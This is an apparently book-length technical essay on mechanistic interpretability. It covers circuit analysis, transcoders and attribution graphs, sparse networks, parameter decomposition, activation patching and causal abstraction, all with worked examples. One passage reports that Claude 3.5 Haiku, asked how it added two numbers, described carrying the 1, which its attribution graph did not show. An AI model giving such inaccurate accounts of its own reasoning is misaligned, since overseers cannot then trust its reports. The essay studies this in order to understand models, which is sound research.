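Interpretability researchers do static analysis when they multiply weight matrices together to find which tokens an attention head would attend to. They record and change activations much as a reverse engineer uses a debugger. The nearest equivalent of a decompiler is a replacement model, a second network that imitates the first and has parts that are easier to describe.

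The analogy is weakest for decompiling. A compiled program began as source code that someone divided into functions and variables, and much of that structure survives in the binary because the compiler followed known rules. A trained network never had source code. A replacement model only approximates the network, and researchers have no original program to check it against. They therefore sometimes test their tools on networks whose weights were compiled from a known program.

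Tracing also reveals less about a transformer than about an ordinary program. An ordinary program skips the branches it doesn't need, so a record of one run shows which instructions mattered. A standard transformer multiplies by the weights of every layer for every token, whether or not they affect the answer.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps for reverse engineering an engine, a piece of software or a neural network: breaking it into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals. Even the first step is unsolved for neural networks, because neurons, attention heads and layers often do several unrelated jobs.

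Researchers were already trying to decompile networks in the 1990s. Barez and colleagues connect today's work on circuits with studies in which Giles, Omlin and others extracted finite automata from recurrent networks. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and a rule giving the next state for each input symbol. For example, an automaton that checks whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s needs only two states, "even" and "odd", and switches between them only when it reads a 1.

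A recurrent network reads such a string one symbol at a time and updates a vector of activations after each one. The researchers divided the range of each activation into a few intervals, so every vector fell into one of a finite number of boxes. They treated each box as a state, recorded which box each symbol led to from there, and merged states that behaved identically.

Giles and colleagues reported in 1992 that some of the extracted automata classified new strings better than the networks they came from. This helps someone who wants to learn the grammar, but it also means that such an automaton doesn't describe the network exactly, since it leaves out the network's mistakes. The method is also hard to scale, because dividing the range of each of the 768 numbers in GPT-2 small's residual stream into three intervals gives about $10^{366}$ possible boxes.

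### Reading induction heads from the weights

The induction circuit, which completes "A B … A" with "B", is one of the clearest algorithms researchers have found in language models. The Dursley example described what its two heads do while the model runs. With static analysis, a researcher can also predict this behaviour from the weights of a small attention-only model.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The circuit should predict "Sally". Write $e_x$ for the embedding of token $x$. At "Sally", the earlier head attends to the preceding position and adds $M_1 e_{\text{Aunt}}$ to the stream, where $M_1$ is that head's output-value matrix. The later head then compares the final "Aunt" with every position, using its query-key matrix $Q$. Its score for the position of "Sally" therefore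 includes the term

$$e_{\text{Aunt}}^{\top}\,Q\,M_1\,e_{\text{Aunt}}$$

More generally, $e_x^{\top} Q M_1 e_y$ is the extra score when the current token is $x$ and the token before the attended position is $y$. A researcher can tabulate this number for every pair of tokens. If the two heads form an induction circuit, the entries where $x$ and $y$ are the same token will be much larger than the others.

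The later head must also copy the token it attends to. Multiplying the embeddings by this head's output-value matrix $M_2$ and then by the unembedding gives another table, which lists how much attending to each token raises the logit of every possible next token. In a copying head, attending to "Sally" mainly raises the logit of "Sally".

Suppose the matching position scores 5 and the other 13 positions in the example, counting punctuation marks, score 0. Softmax then gives "Sally" $e^5/(e^5+13)$, or 92%, of the attention. The rule depends only on whether two tokens match, so unlike a stored list of common word pairs, it works on a pair of names that never occurred together in training. In larger models, feed-forward layers and many more heads change the stream between the two heads, so these tables no longer give the full score.

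### Two ways to add on a clock

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues reverse engineered a one-layer transformer that had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network used trigonometry to add numbers modulo 113. Sharkey and colleagues cite this method as a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect.

The same method on a 12-hour clock has three steps:

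1. **Place each number on a circle.** Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270 degrees and 5 becomes 150. The embedding stores the cosine and sine of each angle: (0, −1) for 9 and (−0.87, 0.5) for 5.
2. **Add the angles.** The network cannot simply add the two vectors, because that would not add their angles. It multiplies their entries, following the addition formulas:

$$\cos(a+b)=\cos a\cos b-\sin a\sin b = 0\times(-0.87)-(-1)\times 0.5 = 0.5$$

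$$\sin(a+b)=\sin a\cos b+\cos a\sin b = (-1)\times(-0.87)+0\times 0.5 = 0.87$$

3. **Score every possible answer.** The point (0.5, 0.87) lies at 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock. The unembedding gives each candidate $c$ the score $\cos(a+b-c)$, which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others.

The nearest wrong answers, 1 and 3, score 0.87, close to the right answer's score of 1. With 113 numbers on the circle, they would score 0.998. The network widens the gap by using several circles at once, on which the numbers go round at different speeds. Suppose a second circle multiplies every angle by 5. The right answer, 2, still scores 1 on that circle, but 1 and 3 score −0.87. Adding the scores from both circles gives 2 for the right answer and 0 for its neighbours. The highest-scoring wrong answers, 0 and 4, get 1.

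Nanda and colleagues found this structure in the network's weights and activations. They tested their account by removing particular frequencies, the speeds at which numbers go round. The network's performance got much worse when they removed the frequencies in their account, but not when they removed the others.

Later that year, Zhong and colleagues found that some networks solve the same task with a different algorithm, which they called the pizza algorithm. It starts from the same circle but averages the two points, so it needs no multiplication at this stage. For 9 and 5, the average is (−0.43, −0.25), at 210 degrees, halfway between 270 and 150. Doubling 210 gives 420, which is the same angle as 60, or 2 o'clock.

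Two numbers on a circle have two halfway directions, in this case 210 and 30 degrees, but both give 60 degrees when doubled. The network therefore needs only the line through the centre on which the average lies. An absolute value can provide that, because it is the same for opposite points on the circle, and two ReLU neurons can compute it.

The pizza algorithm gets no signal from a circle when the two numbers are opposite each other on it, as 10 and 4 are on the clock, because their average is the centre, which carries no information about their sum. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still give a weak signal. A network can compensate by adding circles with different weak pairs. In the clock algorithm, the signal is equally strong however far apart the numbers are, and Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart.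 Their networks with ordinary attention used the clock, those that had to attend equally to both numbers used the pizza, and some combined several methods.

Two different algorithms can answer every possible question correctly, so you can't tell from a perfect score which one a network uses. A reverse engineer who finds an algorithm that fits the outputs still has to check the network's intermediate steps.

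### Tracing one prompt through a large model

Nobody can read a commercial language model weight by weight in this way, so Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained transcoders to replace its feed-forward layers. Whereas an SAE reconstructs an activation from features, a transcoder predicts a feed-forward layer's output from its input, so the transcoder's features stand in for the layer's computation as well as its result.

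They used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the feature activations and $\hat y^{\ell}$ is the predicted output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. One feature can replace computation that the original model repeats over several layers, which shortens the resulting circuits. In one example, a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features collapsed into features at a single layer. But the shorter version left out a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other.

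The researchers replaced the feed-forward layers in an 18-layer test model, and the modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. They had left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text.

To study a single prompt, researchers build a local replacement model. They keep the attention patterns and normalisation factors that the original model computed for that prompt, and add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original model's. This construction guarantees that the local model gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

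The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the total weight of all direct paths between them. Because the researchers have frozen everything non-linear between features, the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. Suppose a feature for saying "Austin" receives 3 × 0.5 from a Texas feature, 2 × 0.4 from a feature for saying a capital, and −0.1 from an error term. Its input is 2.2, and Texas supplies most of it.

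A full graph can have millions of edges. The software removes nodes that have little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold, and the smaller graph explains 20% less of the behaviour. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, using 30 million features. Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph shows a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, alongside a more direct shortcut. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California ones, it answered "Sacramento".

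The researchers also studied how Haiku adds. For 36 + 59, one group of features estimates that the sum is near 92, while another computes the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they produce 95. When asked how it had reached the answer, Haiku described carrying the 1, which is not what the graph showed. The feature for adding a final 6 and 9 was also active when Haiku predicted the year 1995 in a citation to volume 36 of a journal. Replacing it with the feature for adding two 9s changed the prediction to 1998. This is good evidence for a reusable addition step, because nothing in the citation looks like a sum.

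In the best-known result, the researchers gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a rhyming second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "habit". Time magazine reports that suppressing the rhyme feature made the line end in "jaguar". The planned word also affected the wording before it, since the "rabbit" features helped to produce "like" in the phrase that compares hunger to a rabbit.

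These interventions worked only at the line break. When the researchers inserted "rabbit" or "green" features there in 25 randomly chosen poems, Haiku ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. This is strong evidence that Haiku can represent a later word and write towards it, but how often it does so is less clear. The researchers found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have lacked the right features, or Haiku may not always plan. *What's the plan?* (2026) has since described similar planning circuits in other language models.

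### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs cover a small part of what the model does. Anthropic told Time that it takes a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits for a prompt of tens of words.

The largest omission is how the model computes its attention patterns. The researchers hold these patterns fixed, so a graph can show what information moved between tokens but not why the model attended there. For the Aunt Sally text, the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" raised the logit of "Sally", but it doesn't show the match with "Aunt". Elhage and colleagues had read that matching step from the weights of a small model in 2021.

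Error terms can also hide most of a computation. When the researchers gave Haiku a request for malware written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes at those letters were error terms, so the researchers could not trace why Haiku refused. Graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. A graph of a confident answer about Michael Jordan would omit the suppressed features unless a researcher thought to add them.

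Finally, the transcoder may produce the right output through a different computation from the original model's. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same change in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably in later layers. They therefore treat each graph as a source of hypotheses and check the important steps by intervening on the original model.

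Other groups can now make these checks too. In May 2025, Anthropic released a library that produces the graphs for models with public weights (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and two other organisations have since published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a site for exploring model features.

### Training a network that is easier to read

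A circuit made of transcoder features may reflect the researchers' choice of transcoders to replace parts of the model, as well as the model's own mechanism. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training simpler networks. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains, so each neuron has few connections to explain.

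The OpenAI team trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of nodes, that still performed well when they fixed every other node at its average activation. Each node was very small, such as one neuron or one entry that a layer reads from the residual stream. At any given level of performance, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit's nodes from an otherwise intact model severely harmed the model's performance on the task.

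One circuit closes a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

- One neuron in the first feed-forward layer is positive at any opening quotation mark.
- Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
- An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal as its key, to find the opening mark, and the other's as its value, to copy the type.

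This is close to the readable code that reverse engineers hope for. The components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, nine of them in the circuit, so even a full account of what they do looks feasible.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two at the end of a list. It averages an open-bracket signal over all the preceding tokens and tests whether the average exceeds a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists. Two open brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, but among 40 tokens they average 0.05, less than a single bracket among 10. The full model did fail on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence for the explanation than the size of the circuit, because the researchers hadn't used those inputs to find the circuit.

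Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the best systems. The researchers have therefore started to connect sparse models to existing ones through "bridges", which translate activations in both directions. In one test, they changed the sparse model's activations for quotation-mark type and translated the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

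As part of his point about variables, Olah suggested that if every feature had a clear meaning, one could understand each weight separately as a connection between two features. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests this and reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which was not true of ordinary models.

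### Taking the weights apart

Researchers use parameter decomposition to try to split an ordinary trained network's weights into separate mechanisms without changing the network. The reasoning, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) summarises it, is that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, researchers should look for them there.

The original method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), learns a set of components that add up to the whole network, and uses only the few most relevant ones for each input. Every component is as large as the network itself, which makes the method expensive. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), also from 2025, splits each weight matrix into much smaller pieces:

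$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}+\Delta$$

The pieces have the same form as in singular value decomposition, but the directions don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. The method can therefore, in principle, separate mechanisms that overlap. The remainder $\Delta$ should be small.

A second network learns to estimate each piece's importance for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. A piece with importance 1 has to stay at full strength, while one with importance 0 can be set anywhere from 0 to full strength, which should hardly change the output. Training rewards accurate outputs and penalises using many pieces.

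The unimportant pieces must be removable in any combination, because removing them all at once is too weak a test. Suppose one piece adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, although each affects it. The requirement also rules out a decomposition that memorises the data with a separate component for each input, because such components would give the right answers individually but interfere with one another when several were present.

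SPD tests random combinations of pieces. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) added a search for the combinations that do the most damage, and applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They got about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered for any one token. Some pieces in the attention layers extended over several heads, so the method can describe computations that heads share, which attribution graphs with fixed attention patterns cannot explain.

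The decomposition is far from complete. When the model ran on only the pieces with an importance above zero, it predicted text about as well as it had after 12% of its training. The decomposition is also vulnerable to a search for supposedly unimportant pieces that do damage when removed together. After 20 search steps, removing such pieces changed the output moderately, but after 320 steps the output bore little relation to the original. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think the decomposition has to resist such searches completely, because a long search can find combinations that nobody would otherwise try. They say they don't know how much resistance is enough.

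They also compared parameter decomposition with transcoders. With each method's usual training objective, parameter decomposition reproduced the model's predictions better for a given number of active parts. That clear lead disappeared when they trained all the methods on the same objective, although the transcoders did worse when evaluated on a different one.

A better practical test is whether understanding a piece lets someone change the program. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a piece that helps the model complete emoticons and edited its output direction by hand so that the model would write "o" after a colon. The edit worked, but a conventional small update trained on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects. When trained on 10 examples, the update disturbed unrelated text more than the manual edit did. The researchers say they picked a favourable case, because the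 model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to emoticons alone.

Software reverse engineers often study only the function they care about, such as the one that checks a password. Researchers have begun to do the same with a neural network's weights. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) introduces a version of parameter decomposition that recovers only the mechanisms a network uses on a chosen set of inputs. This takes much less computing power than decomposing the whole model, but the researcher has to know in advance which inputs matter.

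## What did it take from causal inference?

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that studies when data and experiments justify a claim about cause and effect. It rests on the difference between observing and intervening. A falling barometer predicts a storm because low air pressure causes both, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the theory, writes the probability of a storm when we observe a low needle as $P(\text{storm}\mid\text{needle low})$, and the probability when someone sets the needle low by hand as $P(\text{storm}\mid do(\text{needle low}))$.

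Networks raise the same problem, because every activation depends on the input. If a text contains a name, many neurons may respond to it, and all of them may correlate with the model's answer even if only a few affect it. A probe measures only correlation. Ablation intervenes on a component, but it often removes much of what the component does at once. Causal inference gave researchers a way to change only what differs between two inputs and to trace the route the effect takes.

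### Direct and indirect effects

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, considers a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may also affect the disease. The drug therefore has a direct effect and an indirect one through aspirin, the mediator. Let $Y(x,z)$ be a patient's outcome with treatment $x$ (1 if treated, 0 if not) and aspirin intake $z$, and let $Z(x)$ be the aspirin the patient would take under treatment $x$. Then

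$$\text{total}=Y(1,Z(1))-Y(0,Z(0))$$

$$\text{direct}=Y(1,Z(0))-Y(0,Z(0)),\qquad \text{indirect}=Y(0,Z(1))-Y(0,Z(0))$$

For the direct effect, the patient gets the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. For the indirect effect, the patient doesn't get the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. Pearl calls these the "natural" direct and indirect effects. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland had already defined the direct effect in 1992 as the "pure direct effect".

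In a linear system the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, but in other systems they may not. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only if given a drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The total effect is 1, because giving the drug cures this patient. The direct effect is 0, and the indirect effect is also 0 if aspirin does nothing on its own.

Doctors can rarely measure natural effects, because they would have to observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. Estimating these effects from groups of patients usually requires extra assumptions. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, can run the same text through a network as often as they like and set any component to the value it had on a different text.

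### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought causal mediation analysis to language models in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*. They treated a change in the text as the treatment and a neuron or attention head as the mediator, through which the change could affect the outcome. Their outcome was the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she".

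After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. The total effect of changing "nurse" to "man", measured as a proportional increase, was therefore about 93. To find the indirect effect through one neuron, the researchers kept "nurse" in the text and set that neuron to the value it takes for "man". To find the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" and held the neuron at its value for "nurse".

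They tested neurons on 2,873 sentences about professions. They tested attention heads on texts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", where the continuation "was caring" implies that "she" is the nurse and "was screaming" implies the farmer. They changed "she" to "he" and patched each head's attention weights. In GPT-2 small, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them, and changing 4% of the neurons matched the effect of changing every neuron. The most important heads were mostly in the middle layers, and the most important neurons were in the embedding and first layer. An untrained GPT-2 small had a total effect of 0.12 on the profession sentences, compared with 112 for the trained model, so the bias comes from training.

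The other 134 heads may still influence the result. The team's longer paper, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), reports that many heads reduce the effect, so a small group that increases it can match the full set. In both papers, the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total effect, which surprised the researchers because a transformer isn't linear.

### Activation patching

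Interpretability researchers now usually call this kind of intervention activation patching. An example with one attention head has four steps:

1. **Clean run.** Run "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and save the activations. Suppose the logit of "Mary" is 3 higher than that of "John".
2. **Corrupted run.** Change the second "John" to "Mary", so that "John" becomes the right answer. The logit of "Mary" minus that of "John" is now −1.
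3. **Patched run.** Run the corrupted text again, but replace the head's output at one position with the output saved from the clean run. Let all later layers recompute. Suppose the difference rises to 2.
4. **Score.** Divide the change that the patch produced by the full gap between the two runs:

$$\frac{2-(-1)}{3-(-1)}=\frac{3}{4}=75\%$$

A score of 0% means the patch had no effect, and 100% means it fully restored the clean result. Scores for different components can add up to more than 100%, so they don't show each component's share of the effect. If one head passes information to another, for example, patching either one alone might restore 75%.

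Researchers can also copy activations in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and the results can differ. Suppose the model needs two heads to get the answer, as Pearl's patient needs both the drug and aspirin. Restoring one head in the corrupted run doesn't recover the answer, but corrupting either head in the clean run is enough to lose it. If either head is enough, restoring one recovers the answer, and the model still gets it when one is corrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommended in 2024 that researchers patch in both directions.

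### Paths and shortcuts

Patching a head can affect every later component, so the score doesn't show which route the effect took. Path patching isolates one route. To measure how head A affects a later head B, a researcher

1. replaces A's output with its output on another text, while holding all other heads at their original values, and records what B then receives;
2. runs the original text again with only B's input changed in this way, and lets everything after B recompute.

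This is a version of what Pearl calls a path-specific effect. He showed that some of these effects cannot be estimated from population data, even under strong assumptions. A researcher with a copy of the network, however, can compute them directly.

The cost comes from the number of runs. On a text of 15 tokens, GPT-2 small has 2,160 combinations of head and position, and each needs its own patched run. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates them all at once from the gradient of the score $m$:

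$$\text{effect}\approx(a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{corrupted}})\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\Big|_{a_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. But it assumes the score changes along a straight line. Suppose $m=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-1)$ and $a$ is 0 in the corrupted run and 4 in the clean one. The true effect is 3, but the gradient at 0 is 0, so the estimate is 0. Later versions average the gradient over several points between the two runs. At 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, the gradients are 0, 1, 1 and 1. Their average is 0.75, and multiplying it by the change of 4 gives the true effect of 3.

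Researchers have also automated the search for circuits. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC, which works backwards from the output and replaces each connection's signal with its value from a corrupted run. If the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC discards the connection. They tried it on a task where GPT-2 small must complete a range of years with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. The threshold determines the circuit's size, but the method provides no way to tell which threshold is right.

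### How GPT-2 small finds the other name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John. In this task, called indirect object identification, each text names two people, then repeats one of them as the giver, and the model should name the other. Across 100,000 texts, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7%, perhaps because it used a stricter measure, such as whether the model ranks the right name above every other word.

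A simple program solves the task. It lists the names, crosses out any that occur twice and outputs the one that remains. To see whether the model does something similar, Wang and colleagues started from the logits and worked backwards. They patched in activations from sentences with three unrelated names, looking first for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. They found 26 heads, in seven classes:

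| Class | Role in the Mary and John text |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", attend to that token and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first one and send a similar signal |
| S-inhibition heads (four) | At the end of the text, use these signals to turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
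| Name movers (three) | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers (two) | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name movers (eight) | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

The evidence that name movers copy names is good. When the researchers multiplied a name's vector by a name mover's output-value matrix and then by the unembedding, the same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

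They also found that the heads communicate mainly by position, which the simple program would not have suggested. Patching in a false position from the induction and duplicate token heads lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Patching in a different name at the same position had less than 8% of that effect. The signal therefore mostly indicates where the repeated name first occurred, not which name it was.

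To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages. The circuit kept a logit difference of 3.10, or 87% of the full model's. Two facts make this figure less impressive. They left the feed-forward layers in place, and the model could not do the task when they removed every such layer after the first. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads scored about as well.

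They therefore added a test of completeness, which checks whether the circuit and the full model still perform alike after the same heads are removed from both. The circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for difficult cases, they found sets whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the model 3.09 apart, a gap nearly as large as the full model's own logit difference. The simpler circuit did about as badly in this search.

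The team also used the circuit to predict errors. They put a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of each text, so that both names occurred twice. The model gave the wrong name the higher probability in 23.4% of these texts, compared with 0.7% of ordinary ones and 0.4% of texts whose middle sentence repeated "John" instead. Errors rose as predicted, but the simple program would cross out both names and have nothing left to output. The model still gave the right name the higher probability more than three-quarters of the time. In 2024, Nainani and colleagues traced this success to a mechanism missing from the original account.

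Other parts of the account have changed too. The negative name movers turned out to be copy-suppression heads. Self-repair also occurs in models trained without dropout, which counts against Wang and colleagues' guess that dropout produced the backup heads. In 2024, Merullo and colleagues found a similar mechanism in GPT-2 medium and reported that about 78% of the heads in that circuit also belong to the circuit for a different task, naming an object's colour. Hu and colleagues cite this and related work as evidence that an algorithm can stay fairly stable while the components that carry it out change. The general algorithm is therefore more likely to hold in other models than the list of 26 heads.

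### Testing a program against a network

Wang and colleagues had to judge for themselves how well their program matched the heads they found. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger and colleagues, 2025) sets out a theory that makes this comparison exact. Roughly, a program describes a network at a higher level if changing one of the program's variables has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

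Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks that it first computes the sum of the first two:

$$s=x+y,\qquad \text{output}=s+z$$

An interchange intervention tests this with two inputs. The base input is 1, 2, 3, which gives 6, and the source input is 4, 7, 2, which gives 13. In the program, replacing the base's $s$ with the source's gives 11 + 3 = 14. In the network, the researcher runs the source input, copies the activations from the place that supposedly holds $s$, and pastes them into the base run. The answer depends on what those activations hold:

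| What the copied activations hold | Patched network's answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 6 |
| Only the first number | 9 |
| Only the second number | 11 |
| The final total | 13 |
| The sum of the first two | 14 |

The researcher repeats this for many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the network gives the program's answer. Even an accuracy of 100% wouldn't prove that the network had added the first two numbers by that layer. If the copied activations held 4 and 7 separately, the patched network would also answer 14. To rule this out, the researcher has to check whether some part of those activations carries the first number alone.

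The sum may also be spread over several neurons. Suppose one neuron holds $s+z$ and another holds $s-z$. The base run gives (6, 0) and the source run gives (13, 9). If the output comes from the first neuron, copying that neuron gives 13, the source's total. But the average of the two neurons is always $s$. Changing that average from 3 to 11 while keeping the difference between them gives (14, 8), and the network outputs 14. Distributed alignment search, another method from Geiger and colleagues, finds directions like this average by training a rotation of the activations so that swapping a few of the rotated coordinates has the effect expected from the program.

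### When a patch misleads

**Metrics and corruptions.** The patch that restored 75% of the logit difference looks more effective if one measures probability. The logit differences in the corrupted, patched and clean runs were −1, 2 and 3, which give "Mary" probabilities of 27%, 88% and 95% if only the two names are considered. Measured this way, the patch restores about 90% of the gap. Zhang and Nanda (2024) systematically compared metrics and corruption methods and found that the choice can change which components look important. They generally recommend logit difference, because probability can miss components that work against the right answer. If that answer's probability is already near zero in the corrupted run, such a component can hardly lower it further.

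They also prefer swapping words to adding random noise to the embeddings, which can put the model in an unusual state. Even two sensible swaps may give different results, because they test different things. If the original and corrupted texts both contain two names, a head that only detects names will behave similarly in both, and patching it will do little. Patching it would have a larger effect if the corrupted text had no names. Both results are valid, so anyone who claims that the head "matters" has to specify which texts were compared.

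Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that patching a direction can change the output even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 or −1 depending on some property, but no later layer reads it. The second affects the output but is 0 on every real input. Patching along the diagonal (0.71, 0.71) from (1, 0) into (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). This activates the second entry, a dormant pathway, so the output changes as if the model normally used the diagonal to carry the property.

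In this example, a researcher can detect the mistake by patching only the entry that later layers read, which is 0 in both runs, so the effect disappears. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion also rules out reasonable explanations, and that the illusions found in practice came from how that team had trained and evaluated the method. The toy example still shows that a successful patch isn't enough evidence that the model normally uses the direction. The risk of being misled is greatest when a search has chosen the direction for its effect on the output.

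**Maps that are too powerful.** Distributed alignment search uses a rotation, which is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any map between activations and variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without a limit on the map, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, one of which is that different inputs produce different activations. A powerful enough map can then do the algorithm's work itself, by identifying the input from the activations, looking up the value that the algorithm's variable would have, and choosing new activations that produce the required output.

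They confirmed this on the indirect-object task. With non-linear maps, language models with random weights reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, although they cannot do the task. The problem resembles the one Hewitt and Liang found with large probes. Restricting the map to linear functions avoids it, but researchers may then miss variables that the network stores non-linearly.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) points out that nobody has found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. This is a weak reason to keep using linear maps, since most researchers have looked only with linear maps. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training progressed, which suggests a more informative test. Researchers could report how complex a map has to be to achieve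 a match, and compare that with the complexity needed for an untrained network.

### From one set of prompts to a general claim

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort interpretability claims by Pearl's three levels of causal question. For refusal, the questions would be:

- **Association.** Do certain activations predict that the model will refuse?
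- **Intervention.** Does changing those activations change how often it refuses?
- **Counterfactual.** For a harmful request that the model answered, would a particular change have made it refuse?

Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at a higher level. Joshi and colleagues rated 186 claims from 50 papers and found that readers could take about half of them to mean more than the evidence supports. How readers interpret a claim depends largely on verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", and Joshi and colleagues accept that researchers may use these loosely.

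They say patching can show that changing a component is sufficient to change the output on average, but not that the component is necessary, which they class as a counterfactual claim. Necessity seems easier to test than they suggest for a single prompt, because anyone with the model can rerun the prompt without the component. Vig and colleagues pointed out that nobody can do the same with a patient. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to test. To find out what the model would have done if it had classified a request as harmless, a researcher must know which change to the activations alters only that classification.

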